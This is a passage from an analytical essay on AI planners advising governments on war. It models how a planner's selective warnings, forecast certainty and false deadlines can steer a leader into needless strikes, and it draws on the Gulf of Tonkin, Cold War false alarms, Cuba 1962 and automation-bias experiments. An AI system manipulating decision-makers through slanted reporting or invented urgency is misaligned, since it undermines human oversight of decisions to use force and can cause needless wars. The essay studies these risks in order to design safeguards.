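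A leader who knew about the other four signs could make that correction. But selective reporting can work even on people who know about it, as the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In their example, a prosecutor decides in advance what investigation to run, and a judge who knows exactly how the investigation works convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Although only 30% of defendants are guilty, the prosecutor can get 60% convicted.

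The border crisis has the same numbers. The planner reports "attack likely" whenever an attack is coming, and in 3/7 of the cases when none is. It otherwise reports "no attack". The warning therefore appears with probability

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

An attack is coming in half of those cases, since 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. This just meets the leader's threshold, so the leader strikes in 60% of all cases, although an attack is coming in only 30%. Without a report, the leader would never strike.

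The highest false alarm rate that works for the planner is 3/7. At any higher rate, a warning would leave the leader's probability below 0.5, and the leader would ignore it. In general, if the leader starts at a probability *p* and needs a higher probability *t* to act, the planner can produce a strike in at most *p*/*t* of cases. A leader who required 0.75 would strike in 40% of cases instead of 60%. A more cautious leader therefore approves fewer strikes, but still more than the facts justify.

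The warning doesn't help this leader, who minds needless strikes and unanswered attacks equally. Without the planner, the leader always waits and is wrong in the 30% of cases when an attack comes. With the planner, the leader never waits when an attack is coming but strikes needlessly in 0.7 × 3/7 = 30% of cases, so the error rate is the same. If the planner had reported everything it knew, the leader would have made no errors.

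The result depends on several assumptions:

- The leader knows the reporting rule, including the 3/7, and reasons correctly from it.
- The planner knows whether an attack is coming and has to follow its rule whatever it finds.
- The planner knows the leader's starting probability and threshold.
- The leader has no other source of information, and strikes when the probability is exactly 0.5.

Real warning systems can't determine for certain whether an attack is coming, which limits how precisely they can steer a leader. Steering also depends on following a fixed rule for when to warn, and this requirement matters more. A human adviser who wanted a strike and could say anything would always say "attack likely", and the leader would learn to ignore it. Software is more credible because its warning threshold stays where the designers set it and testers can measure how it behaves. This credibility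 makes it more useful to an honest government, but also more effective for persuasion.

A planner can end up with such a rule even if nobody wants a war. Designers who fear a surprise attack above all would tune the system never to miss one and accept many false alarms in return. If they raised the false-alarm rate as far as they could while the leader still took the warnings seriously, they would reach 3/7. To avoid being steered, the leader needs the evidence behind the warning or another source. Publishing the false-alarm rate would not help, because the leader already knows it.

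### When a forecast stands in for a legal judgment

Toni Erskine warns that a forecast can make an uncertain legal judgment look settled, which she calls "the risk of predicted permissibility". She argues that AI systems bring unwarranted certainty to judgments about the future and reduce them to a single answer. Governments may keep endorsing the rules of restraint while gradually changing what they count as complying with them.

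Suppose the planner puts the probability of attack at 82%. The attack counts as imminent only if waiting would also forfeit the chance to defend, which the figure doesn't measure. The neighbour might be 82% likely to attack in three weeks, which would leave time for mediation and for moving the army out of range. The figure also doesn't establish that force is a last resort or proportionate, but an official who hears "82%" may feel that it settles all of these questions.

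Government lawyers face the same problem because they advise on the facts they receive. The White House counsel who cleared the attack on Iran in February 2026 relied on the plan as officials had presented it. If a planner supplies the wrong facts, a careful lawyer can apply the law correctly and still give advice that doesn't fit the real situation. Ashley Deeks, in the report by Erskine, argues that a state that resorts to force because of an AI error has probably broken international law unless its mistake was honest and objectively reasonable, or another recognized excuse applies. It would be hard to call a mistake reasonable if nobody had asked how often the system raised false alarms.

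Erskine's argument is a prediction about how officials will behave, and no experiment has tested it on people deciding about war. Numbers can also make doubt more visible. A leader who reads "82%" can see an 18% chance of no attack, which "we're confident they're coming" leaves out. The danger is greatest when officials receive the number without being told what it is based on and treat it as the answer to a question the system was never built to address.

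### Raven Sentry and the missing base rate

Between 2019 and 2021, a unit of US special forces intelligence officers worked with Silicon Valley contractors on Raven Sentry, a system for predicting insurgent attacks in Afghanistan. They trained neural networks to find correlations between past violence and open-source data, including weather data, social media posts, news reports and commercial satellite images. The system reportedly predicted the time, place and death toll of attacks with 70% accuracy.

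That figure could mean that the system predicted 70% of the attacks, that an attack followed 70% of its warnings, or that 70% of all its calls were right. An approver would act very differently on each. When a warning arrives, they need the second, which also depends on the base rate (how often attacks happen at all) and the false-alarm rate (how often the system warns when no attack is coming).

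The next table shows how often an attack is really coming when the system warns of one, assuming it catches 70% of real attacks.

| Base rate of attacks | With 30% false alarms | With 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 86% |
| 5% | 11% | 42% |
| 1% | 2% | 12% |

The top left figure matches the single report of field hospitals. Further down the column, the same system's warnings become almost useless as grounds for a strike, because most occasions are peaceful and wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false alarms. If attacks come on 1% of occasions, a program that always predicted peace would be 99% accurate but would never warn of an attack.

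Raven Sentry's developers could learn from the records of a long insurgency, with many attacks by the same enemy. Developers of a system that predicts wars between states would have few cases to learn from and a low base rate. One company, Rhombus Power, says its models predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine four months ahead and later estimated the start almost to the day. Even if that is so, an approver can't tell from one correct warning how many invasions the models predicted that never happened.

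### The Gulf of Tonkin

On the night of 4 August 1964, two US destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, the Maddox and the Turner Joy, reported that North Vietnamese torpedo boats were attacking them. Within hours, President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnamese naval bases, and Congress then passed the resolution he used to widen the war. No attack had taken place. In *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, a history written for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, Robert Hanyok traced how signals intelligence had helped persuade Washington that the attack was real.

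This case is closer than targeting to a decision to resort to force, although the two sides were not fully at peace. North Vietnamese boats really had attacked the Maddox on 2 August, and the United States was supporting South Vietnamese commando raids on the North Vietnamese coast. No AI was involved. The table lists the main signals intelligence reports of 4 August, in Greenwich time.

| Time | Source and content | What became of it |
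|---|---|---|
| 11:15 and 11:40 | Marines at Phu Bai, South Vietnam: boats preparing an operation, possibly against the destroyers | Reached the destroyers and Washington before the shooting |
| 14:40 | Phu Bai: two damaged torpedo boats, one of them named in the warning, were to be towed to port | NSA did not withdraw the warning |
| 16:46 | Navy station at San Miguel, Philippines: North Vietnamese had lost "two comrades" | Contributed to doubts about the attack |
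| 18:38 | San Miguel: the message behind the first warning concerned refuelling | Low priority, issued two hours after the firing stopped |
| 19:33 | NSA headquarters: North Vietnamese had "sacrificed two ships" | Treated in Washington as proof |

The Marines' warning was their interpretation of an intercepted message. They had only the first part, which identified no target, and the Vietnamese phrase they read as "military operations" can also mean a long journey. Captain John Herrick, who commanded the destroyers, did not know this and thought the warning reported an actual plan to attack his ships. When contacts appeared on the radar in rough seas, his crews were expecting torpedo boats. Afterwards he reported that the action left "many doubts", and the pilots overhead had seen no boats.

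Hanyok (2006), in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*, reconstructs what happened next in Washington. Defense secretary Robert McNamara and Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the Pacific commander, discussed by telephone whether there had been any attack, and McNamara decided to hold the strikes until Sharp was certain. Then Sharp received the NSA translation. Sharp told an officer at the Pentagon that it "pins it down better than anything so far". He then told McNamara he was satisfied, and McNamara let the strikes go ahead.

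NSA's translators had apparently joined two separate messages and changed "comrades" to "ships". The first message had been ready to send barely an hour after the destroyers opened fire, too early for a report on the battle, and it probably described the losses of 2 August. The translators did not point out the timing. When McNamara and the joint chiefs listed five reasons to believe the attack had happened, two of them came from this one mistaken translation.

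Johnson recalled in his memoirs that experts had told him "two comrades" could mean two boats or two men. As Hanyok points out, the Vietnamese words for comrade and boat are quite different, so anyone could have settled the question by checking the original text, but nobody did. Some NSA analysts also doubted that the message was about that night, but it seems the briefers either didn't mention these doubts to defence officials or played them down.

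In NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), Louis Giles, the agency's policy director, defended its conduct. He agreed that there had been no attack but denied that anyone had kept evidence from the administration. He said NSA had sent all of its reporting to the CIA, the joint chiefs and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and had made its uncertainties known. He also argued that the strikes rested mainly on eyewitness accounts. As support, he quoted McNamara as telling senators in 1968 that the intercepts were "not the deciding factor". Hanyok checked the transcript and found that a friendly senator had said those words and McNamara had agreed.

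The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a report can reach an agency without influencing the decision. McNamara's five reasons include nothing from the 14:40 report on towing, even though one of the boats in the original warning could not move under its own power.

Hanyok's most quoted figures concern documents that NSA produced after Johnson had ordered the strike. NSA left nearly 90% of the relevant signals intelligence out of its post-attack summaries and the chronology it finished that October, which drew on six of 59 relevant reports. These omissions cannot explain the order to strike, but they did affect later inquiries, because NSA used the chronology to answer Congress in 1968 and 1975. The first summaries also lacked the source notes that such documents normally required, and Hanyok needed extensive research to discover that one quotation was a rewritten order about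 a possible future clash.

The faulty summary was one of several causes. Officials had drafted a resolution on Southeast Asia in June, and Johnson was facing an election against an opponent who would have attacked him for hesitating. A plausible brief may be enough to win approval from someone who already wants to act.

A well-designed AI planner might have done better than the exhausted staff at NSA. Within seconds, it could have compared the Marines' warning with San Miguel's translation of the same message and flagged the contradiction. But that contradiction existed only because two stations had translated the message separately. If one planner had translated everything, "two ships" might have been the only version anyone saw.

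### Safeguards and what they cost in time

US intelligence agencies already have rules for much of this. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which dates from 2007, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainties, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternative explanations. It also defines probability terms numerically: "likely" means 55% to 80%, and "roughly even chance" means 45% to 55%. Under these rules, the planner's "attack likely" in the border crisis would be wrong, because the probability of attack given the warning is exactly 50%. Analysts also must not put a probability and their confidence in it in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse the two.

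A planner could follow such a template with almost no delay. Officials could also require it to keep the originals' quantities and past tense, and they could test its briefs against those originals. Peters and Chin-Yee found that setting the models to give their least random answers cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. But the directive governs intelligence agencies, and a military headquarters could argue that a brief its planner assembled is an operational document. To get this protection, a government would need to extend the rule to anything an approver reads before authorizing force.

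Software can instantly link each sentence of a summary to the reports behind it, but somebody has to read them. An officer who spends ten minutes on each of a dozen claims needs two hours, and a president will not do it personally. It is quicker to check only the claims that would change the decision if they were false. For the reported Gulf of Tonkin attack of 4 August 1964, that would have meant asking a Vietnamese linguist about one word. Links do not reveal reports the planner left out, so the officer also needs to be able to search the full collection.

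Recording dissent takes minutes if the disagreement already exists. On its first page, where the senators of 2002 would have seen it, the brief would name the people who disagree and give their reasons and their own probability estimate. But if one AI planner drafted every agency's assessment, there would be little dissent to record.

The strongest safeguard is a separate assessment by people who work from the raw reports and have not seen the planner's summary. Suppose a second team in the border crisis recognizes 80% of real attacks, gives false alarms in 20% of other cases, and errs independently of the planner. When the planner warns of an attack, the second team's agreement raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, and its disagreement lowers it to 0.2. If the leader strikes only when both warn of an attack, the share of cases that end in a needless strike or an unanswered attack falls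 from 30% to 12%. If the team reads the planner's brief first and simply endorses it, the share stays at 30%.

Such a team needs hours at least. US analysts who already knew the subject took a night to test Netanyahu's claims about Iran in February 2026. The navy needed daylight to check what had happened in the Gulf of Tonkin. Herrick suggested searching for wreckage in the morning, but Washington did not wait. Six weeks later, on 18 September, two other destroyers fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts in the same waters. The joint chiefs prepared another retaliatory strike but also ordered a search. It found no debris or oil slick, and Johnson did not retaliate.

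In Erskine's report, Benjamin Zala recommends limiting what governments use AI-assisted warnings for, with priority given to tasks such as working out how to evade an attack. This safeguard needs no extra time. In the border crisis, a warning could justify dispersing the army but never launching a strike. Suppose being caught with the army massed is nine times as harmful as dispersing it needlessly. The leader should then disperse it at any probability of attack above 0.1, and so could have done it before the planner reported anything.

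Dispersal would also make it safer to wait for the second team. Whether there is time to wait depends on how soon the neighbour could attack, and the leader gets that estimate from the planner too.

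## How deadlines steer the decision

An approver who has no time to check a summary or ask for another option must decide using what the planner has supplied. The planner often supplies the time limit too. That limit may be based on the speed of a missile, an estimate of the adversary's plans or a timetable in the approver's own headquarters, but a countdown on a screen looks the same in each case.

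### Physical, forecast and procedural deadlines

A physical deadline depends on how fast something moves. For a missile attack, staff start from the flight time and subtract the time needed to detect the launch, confirm it and send an order. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), US satellites in the later Cold War could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of a Soviet launch, but one radar system gave only three to seven minutes for a launch from a submarine near the coast. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, estimated that a president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

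An approver can trust a missile's flight time, which is set by physics, but it creates a deadline only if missiles are really in the air and the government has decided to respond before they land. In 1979 William Odom, an army officer on the White House staff, opposed a recent addition to the nuclear war plan that allowed such a response. He thought the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that US missiles were under attack, and he pointed out that the missiles launched in reply would hit empty silos (National Security Archive, 2019). Without that part of the plan, a president could have waited for the first impacts, at the risk of losing missiles on the ground.

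A forecast deadline is an estimate of when the adversary will move. A planner might compare fuel deliveries, cancelled leave and radio traffic with earlier crises and estimate the chance of an attack on each of the next ten days. The approver can ask which signs the estimate is based on, how wide the range of dates is and how earlier forecasts turned out, but nobody can verify the date in advance. In February 2022, US officials warned allies that Russia might invade Ukraine on the 16th, but the invasion came on the 24th.

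A forecast deadline passing without an attack is evidence that none is coming. Suppose the leader in the border crisis puts the probability of an attack at 0.6, and the planner forecasts that any attack has an 80% chance of coming within a day. If the day passes without one, the leader's probability should fall to about 0.23. A planner that postpones its deadline by a day and leaves the probability at 0.6 has made an error that anyone can spot.

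A procedural deadline comes from somebody's rule or timetable. Staff count back from when an operation must begin, allowing time for orders, briefings and flights, or they specify when an offer lapses or a default takes effect. General Caine's deadline of 4pm for the attack on Iran was procedural, although it depended on a forecast that Iranian leaders would meet above ground. Trump himself set the earlier limit of 10 to 15 days for a deal and could have extended it. Procedural deadlines are the easiest to check, because the approver can ask who set the time and what happens when it passes. Often a government that misses one loses a single option but can still defend itself.

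A planner can merge all of this into a single number. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, imagine an officer facing a 60-second countdown beside the authorization button while a synthetic voice announces that delay raises the risk to NATO forces by 42% per minute. She cannot tell whether the countdown marks when drones will arrive, a model's guess of when they will, or only when the software will close the request. The announcement also omits the starting risk. If the 42% compounds, a risk of 1% grows to about 6% in five minutes, while a risk of 20% passes 80% in four.

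### What a day's wait is worth

Until now, the leader in the border crisis has had no way to put a value on time. The table assigns a loss to each outcome.

| | Attack coming | No attack coming |
|---|---|---|
| Strike first | 60 | 100 |
| Do not strike | 160 | 0 |

In either column, the loss from the wrong choice is 100 higher than the loss from the right one, so the leader's threshold for striking is still 0.5. At a probability of 0.6, the expected loss is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 100 = 76 for striking now and 0.6 × 160 = 96 for never striking, so a leader who sees only those two choices will strike.

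Now suppose the clouds over the border will clear, and one more day of reconnaissance will settle whether the neighbour is preparing to attack. Let *r* be the chance that a coming attack lands within that day. If it does, the leader loses 160. If it doesn't, the leader learns the truth and strikes first, losing 60. If no attack is coming, the leader loses nothing. The average cost of waiting is therefore

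0.6 × [160*r* + 60(1 − *r*)] = 36 + 60*r*.

The loss from waiting is less than the loss from striking, 76, whenever *r* is below two-thirds. If the planner estimates *r* at 0.2, the loss from waiting is 48 and the leader should wait; at 0.8, it is 84 and the leader should strike. The planner can thus settle whether to go to war through its estimate of timing, without changing the options or the probability of attack.

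With these numbers, overstating *r* does more harm than understating it. If the planner reports 0.8 when the true figure is 0.2, the leader strikes, for an average loss of 76 instead of the 48 expected from waiting, a difference of 28. If the planner reports 0.2 when the true figure is 0.8, the leader waits, for an average loss of 84 instead of 76, a difference of only 8. False urgency is the worse error because a day's wait would have spared the leader a needless war in 40% of cases.

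More generally, when the probability of attack is *p* (and at least 0.5), waiting for a day that settles the question is better if

*r* < (1 − *p*) / *p*.

At *p* = 0.8 the limit on *r* falls to 0.25, and at *p* = 0.9 it falls to about 0.11. The summary and the deadline therefore reinforce each other. A planner that exaggerates both can steer the decision with only a modest error in each.

The leader may learn less than hoped from a day of reconnaissance. The next table shows the same calculation at *p* = 0.6 for evidence that is sometimes wrong, whether or not an attack is coming. In this calculation, the leader acts on the evidence and cannot wait again.

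| How often the day's evidence is right | Average cost of waiting | Waiting is better if *r* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36 + 60*r* | 0.67 |
| 80% | 56 + 48*r* | 0.42 |
| 70% | 66 + 42*r* | 0.24 |
| 60% | 76 + 36*r* | Never |

If the planner puts *r* at 0.5, the leader should wait for conclusive evidence but not for evidence that is right 80% of the time. So the leader also needs to know how much the day would reveal, which the people who run the aircraft and satellites can say without consulting the planner.

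When a planner displays the warning "the window closes at midnight", the loss is small unless the replacement plan is much worse. Suppose the best strike plan lapses overnight, and striking first tomorrow would cost 70 instead of 60. Waiting for conclusive evidence then costs 42 + 54*r*, and the limit on *r* falls only from 0.67 to 0.63.

Although none of this arithmetic makes a strike lawful, *r* is the part closest to the legal idea of imminence, and a summary that gives only *p* leaves *r* out.

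### Experiments on time pressure and machine advice

The leader in this model calculates correctly however little time remains, but real people may rely more on a machine when they are rushed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology professionals estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it.

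Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment equally often with or without the countdown, in 19 of 280 assessments in each condition (about 7%). In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but there are too few cases to make much of that difference. The AI also helped people under the countdown, when their average error across all images was 15.3 points working alone and 12.2 with the AI. Relying more on a useful system when time is short can be sensible, but it is dangerous when the system is wrong.

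In *Under Pressure*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, participants who had enough time tended to resist poor AI advice. Time pressure reduced that resistance but did not make them rely more on good advice. If this holds for approvers, a short deadline would make them less likely to resist a bad planner's advice without making them more likely to rely on a good planner's.

Other results point the opposite way. An earlier experiment cited in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) found that people were more likely to abandon their first decision and accept the AI's recommendation when they had more time. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer were better at keeping a correct answer when the AI was wrong, but they also rejected more of its good advice. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), people tried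 to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI adviser, and one version paid a bonus for correct answers within a time limit. Various kinds of pressure could improve or worsen people's use of the advice, depending on the conditions.

Some researchers nevertheless treat it as established that haste increases reliance on AI. *Offloading Score* (2026) tested a new measure of reliance by giving 20 people one hour for coding tasks and another 20 people four hours, on the reasoning that a valid measure should give the one-hour group higher scores. Because this design assumes the effect, higher scores in that group would be only weak evidence for it.

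When people see the AI's advice also matters. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, found that rushed people answered faster, with similar accuracy, when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own view. Deadlines therefore favor showing the recommendation first.

Haste prevents people from checking a plan, though these experiments don't support a rule that hurried people obey machines. Wilcox and Metcalf report that in a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025, a team adopted an AI system's plan that ignored resource limits. The players noticed the flaw thirty minutes into the game, and even then one of them objected that "the machine said it was okay". With a twenty-minute deadline, they would have carried out the plan without knowing about the flaw. This is an anecdote from one game,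 and all the experiments used tasks far smaller than a decision about war. A planner built on a language model might also react to the deadline, as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's games.

### Minutes: the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed an all-out Soviet strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles (Wright, 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*). Software that simulated an attack for a test had somehow entered the live warning display. The operators could not have found the error by studying the screens more closely.

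Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded an account that defence secretary Harold Brown had written for Carter. Within 60 seconds, officers at the bomber command and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies, because they received some sensor data directly as well as through NORAD. The satellites and radars were working, but the satellites had seen no launches and the radars had detected no missiles from submarines, although the display showed more than 200 on their way. Brown wrote that officers had identified the warning as false in under six minutes. By then, ten fighters had taken off because of the alarm, as had the president's airborne command post, without him aboard.

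Brown's timings deserve some caution because he was responsible for the system and was reassuring his president. According to a record published by the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, recalled in his memoirs that an aide woke Brzezinski at three in the morning with reports of first 250 and then 2,200 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when the aide rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates this call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

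The Pentagon blamed that June alarm on a 46-cent chip in a NORAD computer, which put the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles. The sensors again showed nothing unusual. The fault recurred three days later, and some bomber crews started their engines, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

Real launches could also raise an alarm. Missile launches from the Kurile Islands, in the Soviet Far East, were not unusual, but in March 1980 one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that NORAD and the Pentagon's command centre then convened an emergency conference to assess the threat.

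The best-known Soviet case is Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at an early-warning centre near Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983. The satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles and partly because the system was new and he distrusted it. Ground radars later confirmed that no missiles were coming. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as missile exhaust.

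Petrov had no authority to launch anything. His job was to decide what to report, a role that an AI planner's summary would now fill. He reasoned that a real attack would be massive, but an officer who relied on that idea would have believed the 1979 NORAD display, which falsely showed a massive attack. Separate sensors gave better protection, and a government would lose that protection if it fed every sensor into one planner and showed officials only the result.

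The political scientist Scott Sagan doubts that the American alarms prove the system safe. He argues that officers might have reacted more dangerously if Soviet missile tests had happened at the same time, or if relations had been worse. An AI planner advising on whether to use force would be used mostly in such tense periods.

### Days: October 1962

A few minutes were enough to check whether missiles were in the air. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, US officials agreed early that Soviet missiles were in Cuba but needed days to decide what to do about them.

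Kennedy learned of the missiles on Tuesday 16 October 1962. The joint chiefs agreed that day that they would rather do nothing than strike only the medium-range missiles. The Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962* recounts that defence secretary Robert McNamara and his deputy outlined three courses of action in the 40 minutes before the evening meeting. One of them included a blockade, so the option Kennedy eventually chose was written down by the first night, but only in outline, whereas staffs were already working on the air strike.

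By the end of the week, Kennedy's advisers had turned the sketch into a plan. On Saturday the National Security Council met for two hours and forty minutes, with the heads of the State Department, the Pentagon, the Treasury and the CIA present, and Kennedy favoured the blockade (National Security Council, 1962). In a television interview that December, he recalled that the 15 or so people he consulted had often changed their minds. If he had had to act on the Wednesday, he said, "I don't think probably we would have chosen as prudently as we finally did" (American Presidency Project, *After Two Years*, 1962).

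Kennedy also described something close to a comparison group. When he told members of Congress about the missiles the following Monday, several wanted a different course. He thought they would probably have agreed with him if they had spent five days on the alternatives. He was explaining a success, so he had a strong motive to think that reflection led to his own view. But later evidence supports him in one respect. Unknown to Washington, Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, so an air strike followed by an invasion was even more dangerous than his advisers believed.

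The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 also had a forecast deadline. On the first day, McNamara argued that any air strike must come before the missiles were ready to fire. By Saturday, intelligence officers thought some of them probably were. The government let the deadline pass, and the United States was not attacked. The deadline had applied only to the air strike, an option Kennedy was moving away from.

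More time does not guarantee a better decision. Officials spent about a year planning the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Kennedy reminded his interviewers that his advisers had also been unanimous about that operation, and they had been wrong.

### When waiting costs lives

On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israeli leaders learned that Egypt and Syria would attack at about six that evening. The chief of staff, David Elazar, asked to strike first from the air. Golda Meir, the prime minister, refused because she feared that Israel would lose American support if it appeared to have started the war. The attack came four hours early, at about two in the afternoon, and Israel lost more than 2,500 soldiers in the war that followed.

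This is a serious objection to slowing decisions down. When an attack is close to certain, a leader can learn little by waiting another day and may lose the chance to defend. In the formula above, the limit on *r* likewise approaches zero as *p* approaches 1. A government known to hesitate might also tempt an adversary to act quickly. In missile defence, people may be too slow to take part at all. Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer, argues for slowing some decisions down in *The Triage Trap*, but accepts that machines may have to act faster than humans against missiles and drone swarms.

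Shooting down an incoming missile does not require a decision to attack the country that launched it. A government can automate interception, where the deadline is physical, and still take its time over the reply. Meir refused to strike first that morning, but she also approved a large call-up of reserves, which improved Israel's defences without starting the war. She judged that American support was worth more than the advantage of striking first. Historians still disagree about how much an air strike would have achieved. The case shows that waiting can do harm, but it does not justify accepting a planner's estimate of *r* without checking it, since even good intelligence was wrong about the hour of the attack.

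### Protecting the time to decide

A government could put one official outside the planning staff in charge of deadlines. The official would record every deadline in a crisis, who or what had set it, and what would happen when it passed. The official would need an independent line to the sensor operators and military units, as the officers in 1979 had, because someone who saw only the planner's output would have no way to check its deadlines. The official could also give the approver the time that software saves. If software writes in seconds the options that used to take a staff all day, the approver could have the rest of the day to question them. But the official may come to pass along every short deadline unchallenged, because an official who allows a delay that ends in disaster will face an inquiry, whereas few will ask who hurried a government into a war it could have avoided.

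Requiring a stated basis for each deadline takes little effort. The planner would have to label the deadline as physical, forecast or procedural, name the evidence, give a range instead of a single hour, and describe what the government loses if it waits. It could also report the tipping point, because the leader in the border crisis does not need an exact value of *r*, only good reason to think it is above or below two-thirds. Talbert proposes a related rule for targeting: the person authorizing a strike must explain in one sentence why this target meets the criteria at this moment, and authorization pauses if they can't. He concedes that people under pressure will find ways around such rules or turn them into a ritual, and a leader could easily repeat a sentence the planner wrote.

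Under a no-action rule, a request that is not approved by its deadline lapses and someone has to make it again, so silence, confusion or a broken telephone line cannot start a war. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, built in the 1980s, was closer to the opposite. It allowed a few officers in a bunker to launch a retaliatory strike if nuclear weapons were detonating and they had lost contact with the leadership. A government might defend that arrangement by arguing that leaders who know retaliation is assured need not rush to launch on a doubtful warning. That argument does not support a default that begins hostilities, because it applies only to retaliation after an attack. A no-action rule still leaves the approver under pressure, however, because a planner can describe the lapse as a catastrophe.

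Reversible steps reduce the pressure itself. Suppose the leader disperses the army before waiting for the reconnaissance. This costs 6 in disruption but cuts the loss from being attacked first from 160 to 100, and the army can still strike the next day. The average cost of waiting becomes

6 + 0.6 × [100*r* + 60(1 − *r*)] = 42 + 24*r*.

Even if *r* is 1, this comes to 66, less than the 76 for striking now. The leader should disperse the army and wait regardless of the deadline the planner forecasts, so an error in that forecast can no longer cause the strike.

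Kennedy valued the blockade for a similar reason. He said it started "at a minimum place" and allowed him to step up the pressure if it failed. But stopping a Soviet ship could have led to shooting, so the blockade was less reversible than moving an army back from a border.

The other side may not recognize a precaution as one. After the false alarm of November 1979, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When reporters later asked whether Soviet officers might respond to American alert measures with their own, setting off a chain reaction, an unnamed US defence official would not rule it out. In the border crisis, the neighbour could mistake a dispersing army for one moving into position to attack. The leader could lower that risk by sending the private warning as the army disperses and explaining the movement in it.

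## How far people defer to machine advice

A one-sided option set, a slanted summary or a false deadline does harm only if the approver goes along with it. Researchers have measured how often people, including soldiers in some studies, accept machine advice. In some experiments people ignored the advice, and in others they usually deferred to it when it conflicted with their own judgment. Much seems to depend on whether they could check the advice themselves.

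Acting on a machine's wrong advice is an error of commission. In the border crisis, the leader would make one by ordering a strike because the planner warned of an attack, even though a general had just explained that the neighbour holds the same exercise every autumn. If the leader never phoned the neighbour because the planner's options didn't include a call, that would be an error of omission, a failure to act because the machine gave no prompt.

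Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgment, even when the evidence shows that the machine is more reliable. The same person can accept bad warnings and dismiss good ones, so we can infer little about one mistake from a low rate of the other. Most experiments test errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, because showing people a false statement is easier than recording what they failed to think of. This limits their use for studying option framing, where the missing options often matter most.

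### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public. The cadets took part in May 2025. The public group consisted of respondents to a 2022 survey in nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary by comparing its wings, wing tips and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most of these, they gave a first answer, received advice, and then kept or changed their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it was described as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested, and whether its advice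 was right.

The paper's summary tables report that cadets changed their answers 14% of the time and the public 23% of the time, but its text gives 6.5% and 11.6% and doesn't explain the difference. The next table uses the lower figures because only those are broken down by condition.

| Adviser | Cadets who switched | Public who switched |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
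| Described as extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Described as still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |

On either measure, the cadets switched a little over half as often as the public. It made little difference to them whether the adviser was an AI or a human, but they switched nearly twice as often when told that it had been well tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as good calibration, since officers should trust tested systems more. In this experiment, however, the description did not predict accuracy, because the researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random, which the cadets could not have known. An approver who hears that a planner has passed extensive tests may be just as easily reassured, even if nobody tested it on a crisis like the present one.

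Good advice should lead people to correct their mistakes, so Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias by counting how often people switched to an AI's wrong answer. They used the easier rounds, in which people could check the answer against the guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. But the number of trials suggests that these percentages include rounds in which the AI was right, so nobody could have made this mistake. Counting only the rounds with wrong advice gives estimates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI.

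Some of the public's deference may have come from ordinary uncertainty. Members of the public got only 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, while the cadets got 77%. People who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer to someone else's. But the gap in deference between the groups remained after adjustment for practice scores.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. This figure is weak evidence of aversion, because it seems to include everyone who kept their first answer when the AI was right, including those who had agreed with it from the start. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer, and that their design couldn't detect errors of omission.

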